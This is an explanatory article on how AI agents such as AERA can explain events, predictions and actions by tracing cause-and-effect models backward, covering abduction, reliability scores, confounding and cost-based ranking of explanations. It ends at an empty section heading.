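# Causal explanation by backward chaining: how an agent can report why it predicted or did something

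## What it means for an agent to explain from causes and effects

Causal explanation by backward chaining is a way for an artificial agent to explain events in its surroundings, its own predictions and its own actions. The agent stores what it learns as cause-and-effect models, which are rules for how a given state and event bring about a later state. For example, if a hand is holding a cube and lets go, the hand is then empty. The agent makes predictions by running these rules from cause to effect, and finds possible causes by running them from effect to cause. It can also keep a log of its reasoning steps, called an inference record, and look up how it arrived at a prediction or a command.

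Many other methods explain an agent from outside. Engineers may fit a simpler model to the agent's behaviour and explain that model, or have a language model write a justification after the decision. Either explanation can sound right and still have little to do with how the agent decided. An agent that reasons with explicit causal rules could instead report the rules it used.

*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis at Reykjavik University, gives several reasons why an agent should be able to explain its predictions and actions. People in medicine and air traffic control need grounds for trusting a machine, and developers need to find its faults. Rörbeck also reads the European Union's data protection regulation as entitling people to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them.

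### The arm, the cube and the sphere

Rörbeck's main example is a simulated robot arm controlled by AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, an agent design from Reykjavik that learns and reasons with small cause-and-effect models. The arm's hand starts out holding a cube. The agent's goal is to have a sphere at position 15, and its only commands are move, grab and release. It therefore has to release the cube, move the hand to the sphere, grab the sphere, move it to position 15 and release it.

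Each position is a single number. At one point the agent derives the subgoal of having the hand at position 0 from its goal, then derives the command to move the hand by −25 from that subgoal. So the hand must have been at 25, and the sphere was presumably at 0.

### Three questions that begin with "why"

Suppose the agent has released the cube and someone asks why the hand is empty. This is a question about the world, and the answer is that the hand opened on the release command. That answer is wrong if the cube had already slipped out, whatever the agent believes.

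Someone may also ask why the agent predicted, before the hand opened, that it would be empty. The answer describes the agent's reasoning. The release command matched the cause side of one of its models, and that model gave an empty hand as the effect. Such an answer can be correct even when the reasoning is a poor guide to the world. Rörbeck mentions image classifiers that recognised horses by the watermarks on the photographs. "Because of the watermark" correctly explains why the classifier labelled a picture as a horse, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn about horses.

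To explain why it moved the hand by −25, the agent has to mention a goal. It wanted the sphere at 15, and for that it needed the hand at 0. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) describes an imagined agent that notices a dark shape on the path to a water hole and throws a stone at it. Asked why, the agent answers that it wanted to see whether the shape would stay still. If it did, it was not a snake and the agent could keep walking. This answer can accurately report the agent's reason whether or not the shape is a snake.

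The three questions call for different evidence. An experiment on the arm can settle why the hand is empty, but not why the agent made its prediction or chose its command, because a correct account of the arm may have played no part in either. A report on a prediction or action has to be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced it. The literature on AERA uses the word "explanation" for all of this. Eberding and colleagues mean an account of the environment from which an agent can derive plans, which they contrast with the usual aim of explainable AI, explaining the system, while Rörbeck uses the word in both senses.

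### Deduction, induction and abduction

An agent that explains from causes and effects needs three kinds of inference, and the example of a car that will not start on a winter morning illustrates all three.

Deduction goes from a rule and a fact to a consequence. For example, if the rule is that this car does not start after a night of hard frost, and there was a hard frost last night, then the car will not start. If the rule and the fact are true, the conclusion must be true as well.

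Induction goes from particular cases to a rule. Over a winter, the owner notices that the car failed to start after every frosty night and started after every mild one. She concludes that frost keeps the car from starting, though a later morning may show that this rule is false.

Abduction reasons from a consequence and a rule back to a fact that would explain the consequence. For example, if a car does not start, perhaps there was a frost, since frost would explain the failure. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) gives the general form: if P implies Q and Q is observed, one surmises P.

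The surmise can be false even when the rule and the observation are both true, because things other than P may also imply Q. For example, a flat battery keeps a car from starting, but so does an empty tank. No one can list every possible cause. Leake (1995), in *Abduction, Experience, and Goals*, recalls the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that a rule about when a car starts would in principle have to exclude a potato in the tail pipe and endless other obstacles. Deduction has the same problem, because its logic may be valid while the rule it starts from omits a condition that matters in the current case.

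A more general definition in *Building Trustworthy AI* shows exactly where the uncertainty enters. Let T be the theory, that is, the rules and facts the reasoner accepts. Let Q be the observation and A a set of assumptions that the reasoner may make if needed. A selection E from A then explains Q if two conditions hold:

- T ∪ E ⊨ Q (the theory and the selected assumptions together entail the observation);
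- T ∪ E is consistent (the selected assumptions do not contradict the theory).

For the car, let A contain a frost, a flat battery and an empty tank. Each passes both tests by itself, and the definition does not rank them. If the owner reads on her thermometer that the temperature never fell below ten degrees overnight, we add that fact to T. The frost contradicts it and is ruled out, leaving the battery and the tank. Abduction therefore produces a set of candidate causes that would account for the event but that nobody has yet confirmed or chosen.

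Writers use "abduction" to mean both producing candidate explanations and picking the best one, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. A program may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Chaining, intervention and counterfactuals

Forward chaining means running models from cause to effect. The agent takes the current state and an event, finds a model whose cause side matches them, and derives the effect. It can then use that effect as input to the next model. In the arm example, the agent uses forward chaining to predict that a release command will leave the hand empty.

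Backward chaining starts from an effect and looks for its possible causes. If the agent wants the effect, the causes it finds become subgoals, as when wanting a sphere at 15 leads to wanting a hand at 0. If the agent has observed the effect, the causes are candidate explanations. The operation is much the same in both cases, but when it finds several causes, a planner can use any that works, whereas for an explainer they are rivals, and some of them did not happen.

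Planners have another reason to work backward. Eberding and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world has practically unlimited options at any moment, so a search that only ran forward would soon overwhelm it. Starting from the goal limits the search to actions that lead there. They add that a causal model often holds only under certain conditions, called its context, and that the agent has to check these along the way.

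To intervene is to set a variable from outside rather than watch it change. The car's owner may notice that the headlights are dim on the mornings when the engine fails to start, but observation alone does not tell her whether the dim lights cause the failure. Fitting new bulbs does not get the car to start, but charging the battery does, and it also restores the lights. Eberding and colleagues build this idea into their definition of a model, in which a cause is a state together with an event, such as an action by the agent, and the effect is the state of the environment after the intervention.

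A counterfactual says what would have happened if something had been different. In Rörbeck's example, someone tried and failed to open a door, and the counterfactual is that it would have opened if it had not been locked. Nobody can observe this directly, because the door was locked. The closest check is an intervention, which here means unlocking the door and trying it again. If the door opens, that supports the explanation, but some doubt remains about the earlier attempt because the test only shows how the door behaves now.

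### From Peirce to AERA

The American scientist and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce first treated abduction as a separate form of inference. In the pattern that Leake quotes from him, someone observes a surprising fact C and sees that C would be a matter of course if A were true, which gives them reason to suspect A. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, object that later writers mostly treat abduction as a single step of inference from given premises, whereas Peirce regarded it as exploration. A program that only matches an observation against the effect sides of its rules performs this single step, so it cannot propose a cause for which it has no rule.

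Artificial intelligence researchers took up the narrower version. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) traces one line of work from Peirce to inductive logic programming, in which programs learn logical rules from examples. Rule-based expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and can display the rules behind an answer, belong to the same family. In 1995 Leake described a class of programs that explained a fact by chaining backward from it. They built each explanation from scratch and treated it as a proof with some assumptions added. He objected that such a proof requires a correct and complete set of rules, which nobody has for everyday events.

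AERA's designers wanted it to learn its own rules. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts with a small amount of hand-written code, called the seed, and builds models of its environment and itself from experience. The paper reports a prototype that learned to hold a real-time dialogue, using speech and gesture, by observing people. It also assumes that such a system never has enough knowledge or computing time, so its models may be incomplete or inconsistent. Explanation matters more when a machine learns this way, because its designers no longer know in detail what it has learned.

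Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, holds that a machine cannot learn in a general way, without a teacher, unless it generates explanations for its own use. He gives three reasons: a good explanation must refer to relations, above all causal ones, among the parts of a thing and between the thing and its context; learning about something new has to start from fragments and improve on them by reasoning; and the learner must be able to inspect what it knows and how it came to know it. Much of what a learner first believes will be wrong, so it will hold conflicting hypotheses and need arguments for keeping some and dropping others. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation. The main objection is that learning may not require reasoning, since animals and neural networks seem to learn without it. Thórisson replies that neural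 networks did not, as of 2021, learn cumulatively, and that a rabbit does rely on internal explanations, though it cannot voice them. He argues that any process that weighs rival hypotheses on evidence performs the function of reasoning, however it is implemented. But if every such process counts as explanation, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition, and Thórisson leaves its empirical testing to future research.

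Rörbeck, whom Thórisson supervised, asked which existing designs could explain themselves to others. He required them to have causal knowledge, with an estimate of confidence in each piece of it, and to be able to inspect, revise and reason with that knowledge. He judged AERA and NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang, the most promising of four architectures. He argued that because AERA's models link causes to effects, it can use backward chaining to trace the causes of events it has observed, actions it has taken and simulated facts (states it has worked out while trying possible plans).

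The support for this claim is uneven. The arm example covers a prediction and a command, and both explanations come from a visualiser, a program in which a person can follow the steps the agent took. The person is looking up the inference record, which bears on why the agent predicted or acted. For observed events, Rörbeck argues from the form of the models, since they have an effect side that an observation can match and that leads back to a cause. He writes only that it is "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to produce explanations without a human reading its logs, if it had that goal.

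## Building cause-and-effect models that can be read backward

To trace an event to its causes, an agent must already have stored a rule that links them, such as "release commands empty the hand." It must also have stored a record of what happened and when, the conditions under which the rule holds, a way to work out values on the cause side from values on the effect side, and some measure of how much to rely on the rule. AERA keeps all of these in or around its models.

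### Facts, patterns and guards

The smallest unit of knowledge in AERA is the fact, which Nivel and colleagues define as an event, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and the interval during which the event is believed to hold. A counter-fact records that something was absent during an interval. When the agent sends a command to a device such as a motor, the device returns the command it actually carried out, which may be less than the agent asked for. Without this reply, the agent could later attribute an event to a movement that never took place.

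A pattern is a fact with variables in place of some of its values, so it can match many situations. Each model joins a left-hand pattern for the cause to a right-hand pattern for the effect. In the model Rörbeck labels M4, the left-hand pattern is a release command to a hand, and the right-hand pattern is the same hand holding nothing a moment later. In M2, a grab command leads to the hand holding an object.

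A model also contains two sets of equations, the guards. Forward guards compute the values in the effect from those in the cause, and backward guards do the reverse. Sheikhlar (2024), in *Autonomous Causal Generalization*, a doctoral thesis from Reykjavik University, writes out both sets for a command that moves a hand by ΔPOS:

- forward: POS2 = POS1 + ΔPOS and T2 = T1 + 100 ms;
- backward: ΔPOS = POS2 − POS1 and T1 = T2 − 100 ms.

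For the move from 25 to 0 in Rörbeck's arm example, the backward guard gives 0 − 25 = −25. This calculation works only because the agent knows where the hand is now. To explain a movement that has already happened, the agent would need to remember where the hand was before, since many combinations of starting point and move could lead to the same final position.

Nivel and colleagues restrict guards to linear functions and approximate more complicated ones by applying linear ones repeatedly. For a property v and a command c, the general forward equation is v(T+1) = a·v(T) + b·c(T). Solving it for the command gives c(T) = (v(T+1) − a·v(T)) / b, as long as b is not zero. (Sheikhlar prints the inverse as (1 − a)/b times the difference between the two values of v. That would make every command zero when a = 1, as it is for the moving hand, so it is probably a slip.)

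Running a model forward loses some information, and no equation can recover it. For example, a hand is empty whether it released a cube or a sphere. Running M4 backward from the empty hand therefore yields a release command and a time, but not which object the hand released.

When AERA reasons backward from an observed fact rather than a goal, it gives the resulting candidate cause its own likelihood. Nivel and colleagues call such a candidate an assumption.

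### Models that say when other models hold

A grab command is useless unless the hand is near an object. AERA describes such conditions with composite states, which are patterns for several facts that hold at the same time. In Rörbeck's example, one composite state matches a hand at some position. Another matches an object at some position and includes a counter-fact that the object is not a hand. A third combines the two and uses the same variable for both positions, so it matches only when the hand and object are in the same place. It also requires the hand to be empty.

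M3 connects this combined state to M2:

| Model | Left-hand pattern | Right-hand pattern |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | a grab command to a hand | the hand holds an object |
| M3 | an empty hand and an object share a position | M2 applies to this hand and this object |
| M4 | a release command to a hand | the hand holds nothing |

The right-hand side of M3 is another model rather than an event in the world. M3 also gives M2 the object to expect, because the grab command specifies only the hand. Nivel and colleagues call a model like M3 a precondition. A positive precondition predicts that the target model will succeed if it runs, and a negative one predicts failure. Before running a model, AERA compares the likelihoods of the model's strongest positive and strongest negative preconditions.

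Explaining why the hand is holding the sphere requires both M2 and M3, because M2 supplies the command and M3 supplies the conditions under which it could work. Rörbeck compares this with a lit match that starts a forest fire, where the match is the cause and the oxygen in the air is part of the context. Keeping the context in a separate model also lets the agent add, correct or delete a condition without changing the rule about grabbing.

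### How AERA proposes and grades models

Sheikhlar describes three events that trigger learning in OpenAERA, the main implementation of the architecture:

- A command changes a property of something in the environment. OpenAERA then creates a model of the command, a composite state for the circumstances, and a model that connects the two.
- A known model makes a wrong prediction. OpenAERA then creates a new composite state and a model according to which the known model fails in those circumstances.
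- The agent reaches a goal by accident. OpenAERA then creates a new set of all three parts.

In each case, the agent has to decide which circumstances to include. It starts by including every known property of the things involved in the change and leaving out everything else. Suppose a robot hand grabs a red ball while a blue box stands nearby. The new model leaves out the box but requires the ball to be red, because one example cannot show that colour makes no difference to grabbing.

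Later experience raises or lowers the model's standing. Nivel and colleagues define reliability as

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1),

where e is the number of predictions that the agent has been able to check and e⁺ is the number that came true. The extra 1 holds back models with a short record. A model that has been right once out of once scores 0.5, while one that has been right 95 times out of 100 scores about 0.94. Sheikhlar's version leaves out the extra 1, so a single success would already give full confidence. When the reliability of a model falls below a threshold, AERA stops using it. The likelihood of a prediction that passes through several models is the product of their reliabilities, so three models at 0.9 give about 0.73.

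AERA works out a context from evidence, as an example about buses shows. An agent in Reykjavik starts with a model that any bus goes to the university, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. It observes two yellow buses on line 19 that go there, and then a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 that do not. After the second success, AERA compares the two buses, finds that only the plates differ, and creates a precondition for yellow buses on line 19 with any plate, with a reliability of 2/3. From the two failures, it builds a negative precondition for yellow buses with any line number and any plate, with an exception for line 19.

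The reliability of the line 19 precondition then drops to 2/5, although no bus on line 19 has gone anywhere else, because the denominator now counts all four trips. So a score can fall even when the model has not failed. Every bus was yellow, so the agent has no evidence about whether colour matters. If someone asked why the bus went to the university, the agent might answer that the bus was yellow and on line 19, but it would mention the colour only because it had never seen a bus of another colour.

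### Structural equations

Researchers who study causality more often write causal knowledge as structural equations, a form closely associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable v has an equation

v = f(parents, noise),

in which the parents are the direct causes of v and the noise stands for every influence that the model leaves out. The equals sign means that the right-hand side determines the left, as in an assignment in a computer program. AERA's forward guard for the moving hand is close to a structural equation with no noise term.

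As an illustration, take an invented arm with a lamp wired to its controller. The lamp lights whenever the controller issues a release. Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no:

- release = whatever the controller decides;
- lamp = release;
- empty = release, except that in 5% of cases noise flips the value.

The hand is empty after 95% of releases, and the grip sticks in the other 5%. Without a release, the hand is still empty 5% of the time because the object slips.

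Direct causes are easy to look up in these equations. For example, the only parent of "empty" is "release". To represent an intervention, such as switching the lamp on by hand, we replace the lamp's equation with lamp = 1 and leave the others unchanged. We can also use the equations to work out counterfactuals. If the controller issued a release and the hand emptied, the noise did not flip the value that time. We keep the noise as it was, set the release to 0, and find that the hand would have stayed full.

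AERA's models have a success rate but no noise term to hold fixed, so they offer no equally direct way to work out what would have happened on a particular occasion. When an effect has several causes, AERA may also have several separate models with the same right-hand pattern and no equation that combines them. A structural equation, by contrast, includes all the parents of a variable and specifies how they combine, for instance whether two causes are both necessary or either is enough.

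AERA's format is better suited than a structural equation to working back from an effect to the values of its causes. A structural equation computes an effect from its parents, and many combinations of parent values may give the same result. Sheikhlar makes this objection to using a single large nonlinear function to compute the next state of the world from all observable properties and commands, because an agent cannot easily invert the function to find the command it needs. AERA's small models avoid most of that inversion because each has one changed property on the effect side and ready-made backward guards. They also include explicit times, which Sheikhlar notes are usually missing from the models that causal discovery methods produce.

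Neither format guarantees that the causal claims are true. A researcher can write "empty = lamp" as a structural equation, and an agent can store it as a model with a left-hand and a right-hand pattern.

### A model that predicts well and is causally wrong

Suppose a learning agent watches the invented arm and sees the lamp and the hand but not the controller's commands. The lamp lights 100 times, and the hand is empty afterwards 95 of those times. The agent stores a model in which the lit lamp is the cause and the empty hand is the effect, with a reliability of 95/101, or about 0.94. Forward chaining with this model gives good predictions, but backward chaining wrongly gives the lamp as the cause of the empty hand.

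The mistake comes to light when the agent acts. If it wants the hand empty, its model yields the subgoal of having the lamp on, so it flips the switch. Suppose it does this 100 times while the controller is idle. The hand comes up empty only 5 times, exactly as often as with the lamp off. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention, the two results are:

- P(empty | lamp on) = 0.95;
- P(empty | do(lamp on)) = 0.05, with the controller idle.

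Planning therefore tests the model in a way that explaining does not. An agent that only answered questions about the arm could keep citing the lamp as a cause without ever discovering the mistake.

The failures would lower the model's score under the reliability formula, but the score would not show what the error is. After all 200 trials the model has been right 100 times, which gives 100/201, or about 0.5. This number does not describe how the lamp behaves when the controller lights it or when the agent does. To draw the right conclusion, the agent has to separate the two kinds of evidence. AERA's response to a failed prediction might do this indirectly, by adding a negative precondition for occasions when the agent has operated the switch. The predictions would then improve, but the model would still represent the lamp as causing the hand to empty on all other occasions.

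OpenAERA has some protection against this error because its first learning trigger builds models around commands the agent has issued. If the agent controlled the arm, it would learn about the release command directly. This protection doesn't cover the context, which OpenAERA fills with whatever properties were present at the time. The context can therefore easily include irrelevant conditions, as in the examples of the red ball and the yellow buses.

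If the agent cannot act, more observation may not help. The release is a hidden common cause, an unobserved cause of both the lamp lighting and the hand emptying. Suppose the controller issues a release half of the time. The agent then sees the lamp on with the hand empty and the lamp off with the hand full in 47.5% of cases each, and the other two combinations in 2.5% each. If the lamp instead lit at random and itself caused the hand to empty, with the same 5% noise, the percentages would be the same, so the agent could not distinguish the two worlds however long it watched the lamp and the hand. The order of events rules out only the possibility that the empty hand lights the lamp.

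Even seeing the controller's commands would not settle the matter if the lamp and the release always occurred together. The agent would need to see one without the other, for instance if the bulb burned out and the hand kept emptying. Sheikhlar points out that causal inference in machine learning usually assumes that every relevant variable is available and observable, but that in practice hidden variables often interfere. The thesis proposes that failed predictions should prompt an agent to look for properties it has overlooked. This is sensible for an agent that acts, but a passive observer using the lamp model has few failed predictions to learn from.

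### What Sheikhlar tested

Sheikhlar's first experiment compares a model learned from correlations with one corrected by intervention. Four simulated mobile robots have to meet at a point. Each has two position coordinates and two commands, so there are eight positions and eight commands in all. The model has the form

V(T) = A·V(T−1) + B·CMD(T−1),

where V lists the positions, CMD lists the commands, and the matrices A and B record how strongly each earlier position and each command affects each later position.

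The controller first fits A and B to data by least squares. This produces spurious entries, such as one that makes a robot's position depend on another robot's command. The controller then runs tests in which it changes either one starting position or one command and keeps everything else the same. If the distribution of another robot's position stays the same, the controller sets the corresponding entry to zero. Both matrices end up as identity matrices, so each robot's position depends only on its own previous position and its own command.

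Sheikhlar then gave the robots starting positions and command sequences that had not occurred in training, and used the model for a new task in which a single robot follows a circular path. The corrected model had a significantly lower prediction error than the least-squares model. Sheikhlar concludes that causal models generalise across tasks where correlational ones do not. The experiment supports this for a simple case in which the true relations are linear, the robots do not collide, and the controller can observe and set every variable. Sheikhlar acknowledges that intervening on every variable becomes impractical when there are many. The algorithm also ran separately from OpenAERA, so the experiment does not show that AERA can remove confounded models in this way.

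Two further experiments did use OpenAERA, with a robot arm in a simulator. Sheikhlar had added a mechanism for when a model's context only partly fits the current situation. It drops the conditions that do not match, keeps the rest as a new, looser context, and tries the resulting plan. The initial success rate of the new context is the share of conditions that matched.

In the experiment on size, Sheikhlar taught the arm to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide one. The arm then had to pick up a large sphere, a small sphere and a large cylinder. Its learned contexts required a cube, so the standard system could not have applied them to these objects. The new mechanism dropped the condition on shape and kept the one on size. For the large sphere, three of the four conditions matched, which gave a starting success rate of 0.75. The arm chose a suitable grip for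 all three objects.

Sheikhlar describes this as learning that size matters, not shape. The successes show that the objects need not be cubes. But in the account, the arm never tries to pick up a large object with the narrow grip or a small one with the wide grip, so it never tests whether size makes a difference. It kept size in its model because the new objects happened to match the old ones in size.

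In the alignment experiment, the arm had learned to pick up a long rectangular block by first rotating its hand to line up with it, and to pick up a sphere directly. It was then given a second block of the same size and colour as the sphere. The context derived from the sphere matched in seven of eight conditions, for a starting value of 0.875, while the one derived from the first block matched in six, for a starting value of 0.75. The arm tried the direct grab, which was also the shorter plan, and failed. OpenAERA added a negative precondition for rectangular objects that are out of line with the hand. The arm then rotated its hand and succeeded, and it rotated first when given a third block.

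Here the agent found a causally relevant condition by acting on a wrong model. The success rate of 0.875 measured resemblance to an earlier situation, and the arm had not yet tried that plan on any rectangular block. If the agent gave the figure as its confidence in an explanation, a listener would probably mistake it for a record of past successes.

Sheikhlar gave a simpler picking task to OpenNARS for Applications, an implementation of NARS. From one example of a small, light cube, it formed competing hypotheses that an object must be both light and small, only light, or only small. By Sheikhlar's account, it would need several failures before it changed its preference among them, whereas the extended AERA restricts a model after a single failure. Sheikhlar considers AERA's approach faster and more efficient. It is also more likely to restrict a model wrongly, because one failed grasp may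 come from a slip unrelated to the object's shape or angle. The failure in the alignment experiment had a lasting cause, so it does not show how the agent would handle an accidental one. The two systems also did different tasks, and NARS received typed statements rather than observations from a simulated arm, so the comparison does not establish which of them learns better contexts.

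## Tracing an observed event back to its possible causes

With stored models of this kind, an agent can start from something it has observed and work back. Rörbeck holds that AERA can do this, but leaves open when the tracing ends and what happens if an effect is compatible with several values of the cause. A complete procedure, using the facts, guards and contexts that AERA stores, could run as follows:

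1. Take the observed fact, note when it began to hold, and match it to the effect side of every model.
2. In each model that matches, bind the variables to the values in the fact, such as this hand and this sphere.
3. Use the backward guards to compute the values and the time of the cause.
4. Check whether the model's context held at that time.
5. Look for the computed cause among the recorded facts.
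6. If the record does not contain it, assume it, provided that the agent may assume facts of this kind and that nothing in the record contradicts it. Otherwise drop the branch.
7. Treat each cause as a new effect and return to step 1. Do the same for any context condition that an earlier event brought about.
8. Stop when every branch has met a stopping rule, and return the chains as the backward trace.

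Suppose the robot arm has just picked up the sphere, and each command takes 100 milliseconds. The log contains a release at 0 ms, a move by −25 at 100 ms and a grab at 200 ms. At 300 ms the hand holds the sphere. This matches the effect side of M2, the model for grabbing, and the backward guard gives a grab command at 200 ms, which appears in the log. The context in M3 requires that the hand was empty at 200 ms and in the same place as the sphere. Both conditions held, and the agent can trace each to an earlier command. The hand became empty at 100 ms, which the agent traces through M4 to the release at 0 ms. The hand reached position 0 from position 25 at 200 ms because of the move. The trace therefore contains three commands. The grab is the direct cause, and the release and the move set up its context.

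In step 1, the agent finds when the fact began to hold, because the guards work with fixed delays. If it started from the hand being empty at 200 ms, it would use M4 to look for a release at 100 ms and find none in the log. The timing also helps rule out false candidates, since a release cannot have emptied a hand that the camera shows was already empty. But a match in the log shows only that the candidate was present. If someone pulled the cube out of the hand at the moment of the release, the trace would still return the release.

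### When to stop

In the arm example, every branch ends at a command the agent issued. The agent could then ask why it issued that command, but that question is about its goals, and the answer is in the inference record.

Branches that lead to outside events need another rule. *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, by Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, gives the example of someone who notices that their shoes are wet. Wet grass would explain the shoes, and either rain or a sprinkler would explain the wet grass. Rain and the sprinkler are basic explanations because the reasoner knows nothing that would explain them. An agent that always continues to a basic explanation stops where its knowledge runs out, and that point moves as the agent learns. Once it has a model of what makes the sprinkler come on, the sprinkler is no longer a basic explanation.

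An agent may have good reason to stop sooner, since every step back adds a chance of error. If each model is right 90% of the time, a chain of seven is entirely right less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Leake mentions programs that limit the length of the chain, but he prefers a limit that depends on what the explanation is for. A driver whose car will not start after cold nights can stop tracing at the cold and put the car in the garage, without knowing what the cold does to the engine. An investor who wants to buy a stock before it rises gets little help from "the company made strong profits" and needs a cause early enough to predict the profits.

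### Which facts the agent may assume

Without some restriction, the agent could explain any fact by assuming it, for example by saying that the hand is empty because the hand is empty. It could also explain one effect by another effect of the same cause. Kakas and colleagues therefore assume that somebody has specified in advance which kinds of fact, called abducibles, may serve as assumptions. In s(CASP), the reasoning program presented in *Building Trustworthy AI*, the programmer declares each abducible individually.

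A learning agent has no such list, so it needs a rule for making one. Kakas and colleagues find it convenient to allow as assumptions only facts that are not the conclusion of any rule, which guarantees that all explanations are basic. The agent should also treat its own commands differently from other events. AERA's devices report back the commands they carry out, so the record of commands should be complete. If the log has no release at the computed time, there was no release, so the agent should not assume one. Its record of outside events has gaps, so it may assume an unrecorded event if nothing it has recorded contradicts this. For example, somebody may have lifted the cube out of the hand while the camera was pointing elsewhere.

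### When one effect fits several causes

Several models may have the same effect side. An empty hand matches M4, but would also match a model in which a smooth object slips out of the grip. Each matching model starts its own branch, so the number of branches can grow quickly.

A single model may also allow several values for the cause, as when the log lacks the hand's starting position. If there are only a few possibilities, the agent can list them, for instance by reporting that the hand released either the cube or the sphere. It can also leave the value open and report only that the hand released something, or it can give an equation, such as "starting position + move = 0" for a hand that is now at position 0. *Building Trustworthy AI* gives an example of an equation used as an answer. Someone asks s(CASP) about a mortgage without specifying the repayment R or the remaining balance B, and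 the program returns P = 6.14·R + 0.38·B, where P is the amount borrowed. If the agent later learns one of the missing values, it can substitute it into the equation. Reporting the first value the search finds would give a more precise answer, but the agent would have no evidence for the added precision.

### The formal definition and logic programs

Step 6, in which the agent assumes a cause it has not observed, is an abductive inference. The theory T and the chosen abducibles E must together entail the observation O (T ∪ E ⊨ O) and be consistent. Kakas and colleagues add a set I of integrity constraints, which are conditions that any acceptable state of knowledge must meet. They then replace the consistency requirement with the requirement that T ∪ E satisfies I. For the arm, one constraint could be that the log contains every command that took place.

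Abductive logic programming implements the definition as a search. A logic program is a set of rules, each with a conclusion and a list of conditions. To prove a statement, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and then tries to prove the conditions in the same way. If a condition matches no rule, the proof fails in an ordinary logic program, but an abductive one keeps the condition as a hypothesis if it is abducible. For the wet shoes, the search works back through the wet grass and returns two explanations, rain and the sprinkler.

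The set with both rain and the sprinkler also entails wet shoes, but it is not minimal, since either assumption is enough. Preferring minimal explanations keeps the list short, but it doesn't show that only one of the causes occurred, because it may well have rained on a night when the sprinkler was on. Kakas and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the list by collecting evidence. The reasoner can test a statement on which two incompatible explanations disagree and reject one of them. It can also work out what else each explanation implies and drop any whose consequences fail to appear. If it rained, for example, the road should be wet too, so a dry road counts against rain, provided someone has looked at it.

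The formal definition fits an agent like AERA imperfectly. It requires entailment, but a model with a reliability of 0.95 only makes its effect likely. And because entailment is all it requires, a false rule can satisfy it. If the agent believes that a lit lamp empties the hand, then under this definition the lamp explains the empty hand as well as a release command does.

Failures raise a further problem, which *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) illustrates with a small electronic circuit. One input to the circuit's final OR gate is on, so the gate's output should be on, but it is off. Suppose the theory describes only how the gate behaves when it works. Assuming that the gate is broken then removes the contradiction between theory and observation, which is all that consistency-based diagnosis, an established method,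 requires. But the assumption does not entail that the output is off, because the theory does not rule out a broken gate being on. To find the fault by abduction, the reasoner also needs a rule about what a broken gate does.

An agent that has learned only how grabbing succeeds cannot explain a failed grab by backward chaining. M2 links a grab to a full hand, so an empty hand does not match its effect side and the chain never reaches it. To explain the failure, the agent needs models of how grabs fail. OpenAERA starts to build such models when a prediction turns out wrong, as with the misaligned block in Sheikhlar's experiment, so it may be unable to explain the first failure of a given kind until it has learned from it.

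### Choosing by cost

Logic programs can also rank explanations by assigning a penalty to each assumption. In *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization*, the best explanation is the one with the lowest total penalty. If every penalty is 1, this is the explanation with the fewest assumptions. Leake objects to counting assumptions, because two common ones may be more likely than a single unusual one. For example, two independent assumptions with a probability of 0.3 each are both true 9% of the time, while one assumption with a probability of 0.01 is true only 1% of the time. Giving less likely assumptions larger penalties can account for this.

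In *Interpretation as Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues use costs to decide both how far back to go and which explanation to accept. They developed their method, weighted abduction, to interpret short reports about machinery breakdowns. The program treats a sentence as an observation and looks for the set of assumptions with the lowest total cost that would make it true. Assuming a statement has a cost, but anything the program can prove from what it already knows has none. Each condition of a rule has a weight. Suppose a rule says that P₁ and P₂ together imply Q, with weights w₁ and w₂. If assuming Q costs c, then assuming P₁ costs w₁·c and assuming P₂ costs w₂·c. Going back to assume P₁ and P₂ therefore costs less than stopping at Q only when the weights add up to less than 1.

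Hobbs and colleagues use an abstract example to show how one shared cause can change the decision. To apply it to the robot arm, suppose that two grabs in a row have failed and that leaving either failure unexplained costs $10. A weak gripper and a smooth object would explain the first failure, and a weak gripper and a heavy object would explain the second. Each condition has a weight of 0.6, so assuming it costs $6. Explaining the first failure on its own costs $12, so the program would leave it unexplained. Leaving both failures unexplained costs $20, but explaining both costs only $18 because the program counts the $6 for the weak gripper only once.

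The weights also reflect a choice between being informative and being right. According to Hobbs and colleagues, earlier diagnostic programs always looked for the most specific cause, since a doctor explaining chest pains has to offer something like pneumonia. But a reader who sees the word "fluid" should usually assume only that there is some fluid, because a more specific guess, such as lubricating oil, would often be wrong. An agent that explains events to people faces both situations.

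The weakness of the method lies in where its numbers come from. Hobbs and colleagues assigned weights by a rough sense of how much each condition contributes to the conclusion and then adjusted them on sample texts. *Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming* (2015) found no precise formal description of the method's costs in the literature and set out to supply one. Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic*, acknowledge that the weights had no clear meaning in terms of probability, and propose that the weight for a candidate cause should be

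v = log P / log P₀.

Here P is the probability, given that the effect has occurred, that this cause explains it, and P₀ is the probability that no known cause does. If P₀ is 0.1, a cause that accounts for half of all cases gets a weight of 0.30, so a cost of $10 falls to $3. A cause that accounts for 5% of cases gets a weight of 1.30, so the cost rises to $13. The program therefore traces the effect back to the common cause but not to the rare one. Blythe and colleagues report good results on fourteen published examples of language interpretation. They gave the program little more than the rules each example required, so the results do not show how well it chooses among a large number of rules.

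### Choosing by probability

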